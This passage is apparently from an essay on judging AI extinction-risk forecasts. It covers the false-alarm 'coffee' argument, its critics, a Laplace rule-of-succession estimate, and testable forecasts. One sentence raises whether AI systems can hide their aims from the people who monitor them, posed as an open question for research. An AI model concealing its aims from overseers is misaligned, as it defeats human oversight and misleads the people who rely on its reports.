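
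Going ahead with the sale doesn't prove that Amodei is insincere. If he thinks a careful company has to stay ahead of careless ones, he needs the money. But that belief is very convenient for him, so we can't tell from his conduct so far whether he holds it out of conviction or self-interest. It would be more revealing if Anthropic accepted a restriction that made it lose its lead.

These actions also provide little evidence about whether extinction or a lesser catastrophe is more plausible. Amodei's warnings cover economic disruption and biological attacks as well as loss of control over AI. A person who expected only recoverable disasters could have written his essay or signed the July letter.

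### False alarms about coffee

People who expect little harm from AI often point out that people once worried about other things, such as coffee, that turned out to be fine. In a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to work out why anyone finds this argument convincing. He wrote that, taken literally, it is like concluding that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish.

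He looked for a better version. Perhaps the point is that most technologies turn out to be safe, but people make the same argument with overpopulation, which isn't a technology. Perhaps it is that the world never ends, but those who warned of overpopulation predicted mass death, not the death of everyone, and mass death does happen. Alexander's examples are the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. (The war killed about 3% of humanity, so even that would fall well short of a catastrophe as forecasters define it.)

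Alexander then noticed that his own side argues the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had thought this a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But it is a single example, and people have correctly called many things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

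Stories like these work by reminding people of similar ones. Coffee brings to mind the panic over violent video games, while someone on the other side can mention tobacco or leaded petrol, which people worried about too little and too late. Choosing between these lessons requires knowing whether false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anybody has worked this out. He thinks accusations of bias have the same problem, because for every tendency to worry too much, someone can propose a tendency to ignore whatever is frightening or expensive to fix.

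How the speaker found the example also matters. Someone who goes looking for a false alarm will find one whether false alarms make up 10% or 90% of all warnings, so the example is almost no evidence of how common they are.

Collins and Collins, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, reply that accurate and inaccurate predictions of doom follow different patterns. They look at what past moral panics had in common and which cultures are prone to apocalyptic thinking, and they treat workable solutions as an important feature of a legitimate concern. This is a better kind of argument because researchers could test it on a long list of past warnings. But the point about solutions is doubtful, since a danger can be real even if nobody knows what to do about it.

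algon33, in *the doomers were right*, responds to the coffee argument by defending the doomers of the past. Some clearly had a point. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and Alexander notes that kings who feared coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution were correct. But being right about lost jobs or a revolution is very different from being right about the end of the world.

Landau-Taylor's history in Palladium is harder to dismiss than the coffee argument because it describes a series of predictions in which a new reason for doom kept replacing the last one. If the feared result stays the same while the reasons for it keep changing, the conclusion may have come first, as it does in motivated reasoning. Yet he accepts that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits. He thinks the usual mistake is to jump from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". So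 far, though, forecasts of AI's abilities have more often expected them too late than too soon.

A rough calculation shows how far a record of failure can take us. Landau-Taylor describes about seven popular predictions of technological doom, none of which came true. An old rule for such cases, due to the mathematician Laplace, is to add one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases:

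(0 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2) = 1/9 ≈ 11%

By this rule, the next prediction has an 11% chance of being right. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study gave existential catastrophe from AI a 0.12% chance by 2100. Laplace's rule would give a chance that low only after more than 800 failed predictions. The rule is crude and probably overstates the chance of doom, because it starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely. Still, past failures are a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky's 99.5%, but the sceptics need other arguments to be almost certain of safety, such as how hard it would be to kill everyone.

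### Setting the motives aside

If people on both sides have motives, their opposing claims can cancel out. In the earlier example, a forecaster with a motive to predict doom raised your belief from 5% to only 6%, and an equally motivated sceptic would bring it back to 5%. To get further, you need arguments that don't depend on who makes them, such as arguments about whether AI systems could keep a power station running without people, or whether they can hide their aims from the people who monitor them. Researchers who disagree about doom could work together to design tests of these questions.

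Forecasts about the near future will also help, and the tournament's next batch of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been less wrong about the speed of progress.

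A forecast about deadly incidents would bear more directly on extinction. The sceptics in the follow-up study have already said how much such incidents would change their minds. Worried forecasters could likewise say in advance how far their own estimates should fall if, by the end of the forecast period, very capable AI has been in wide use for years and has killed hardly anyone.
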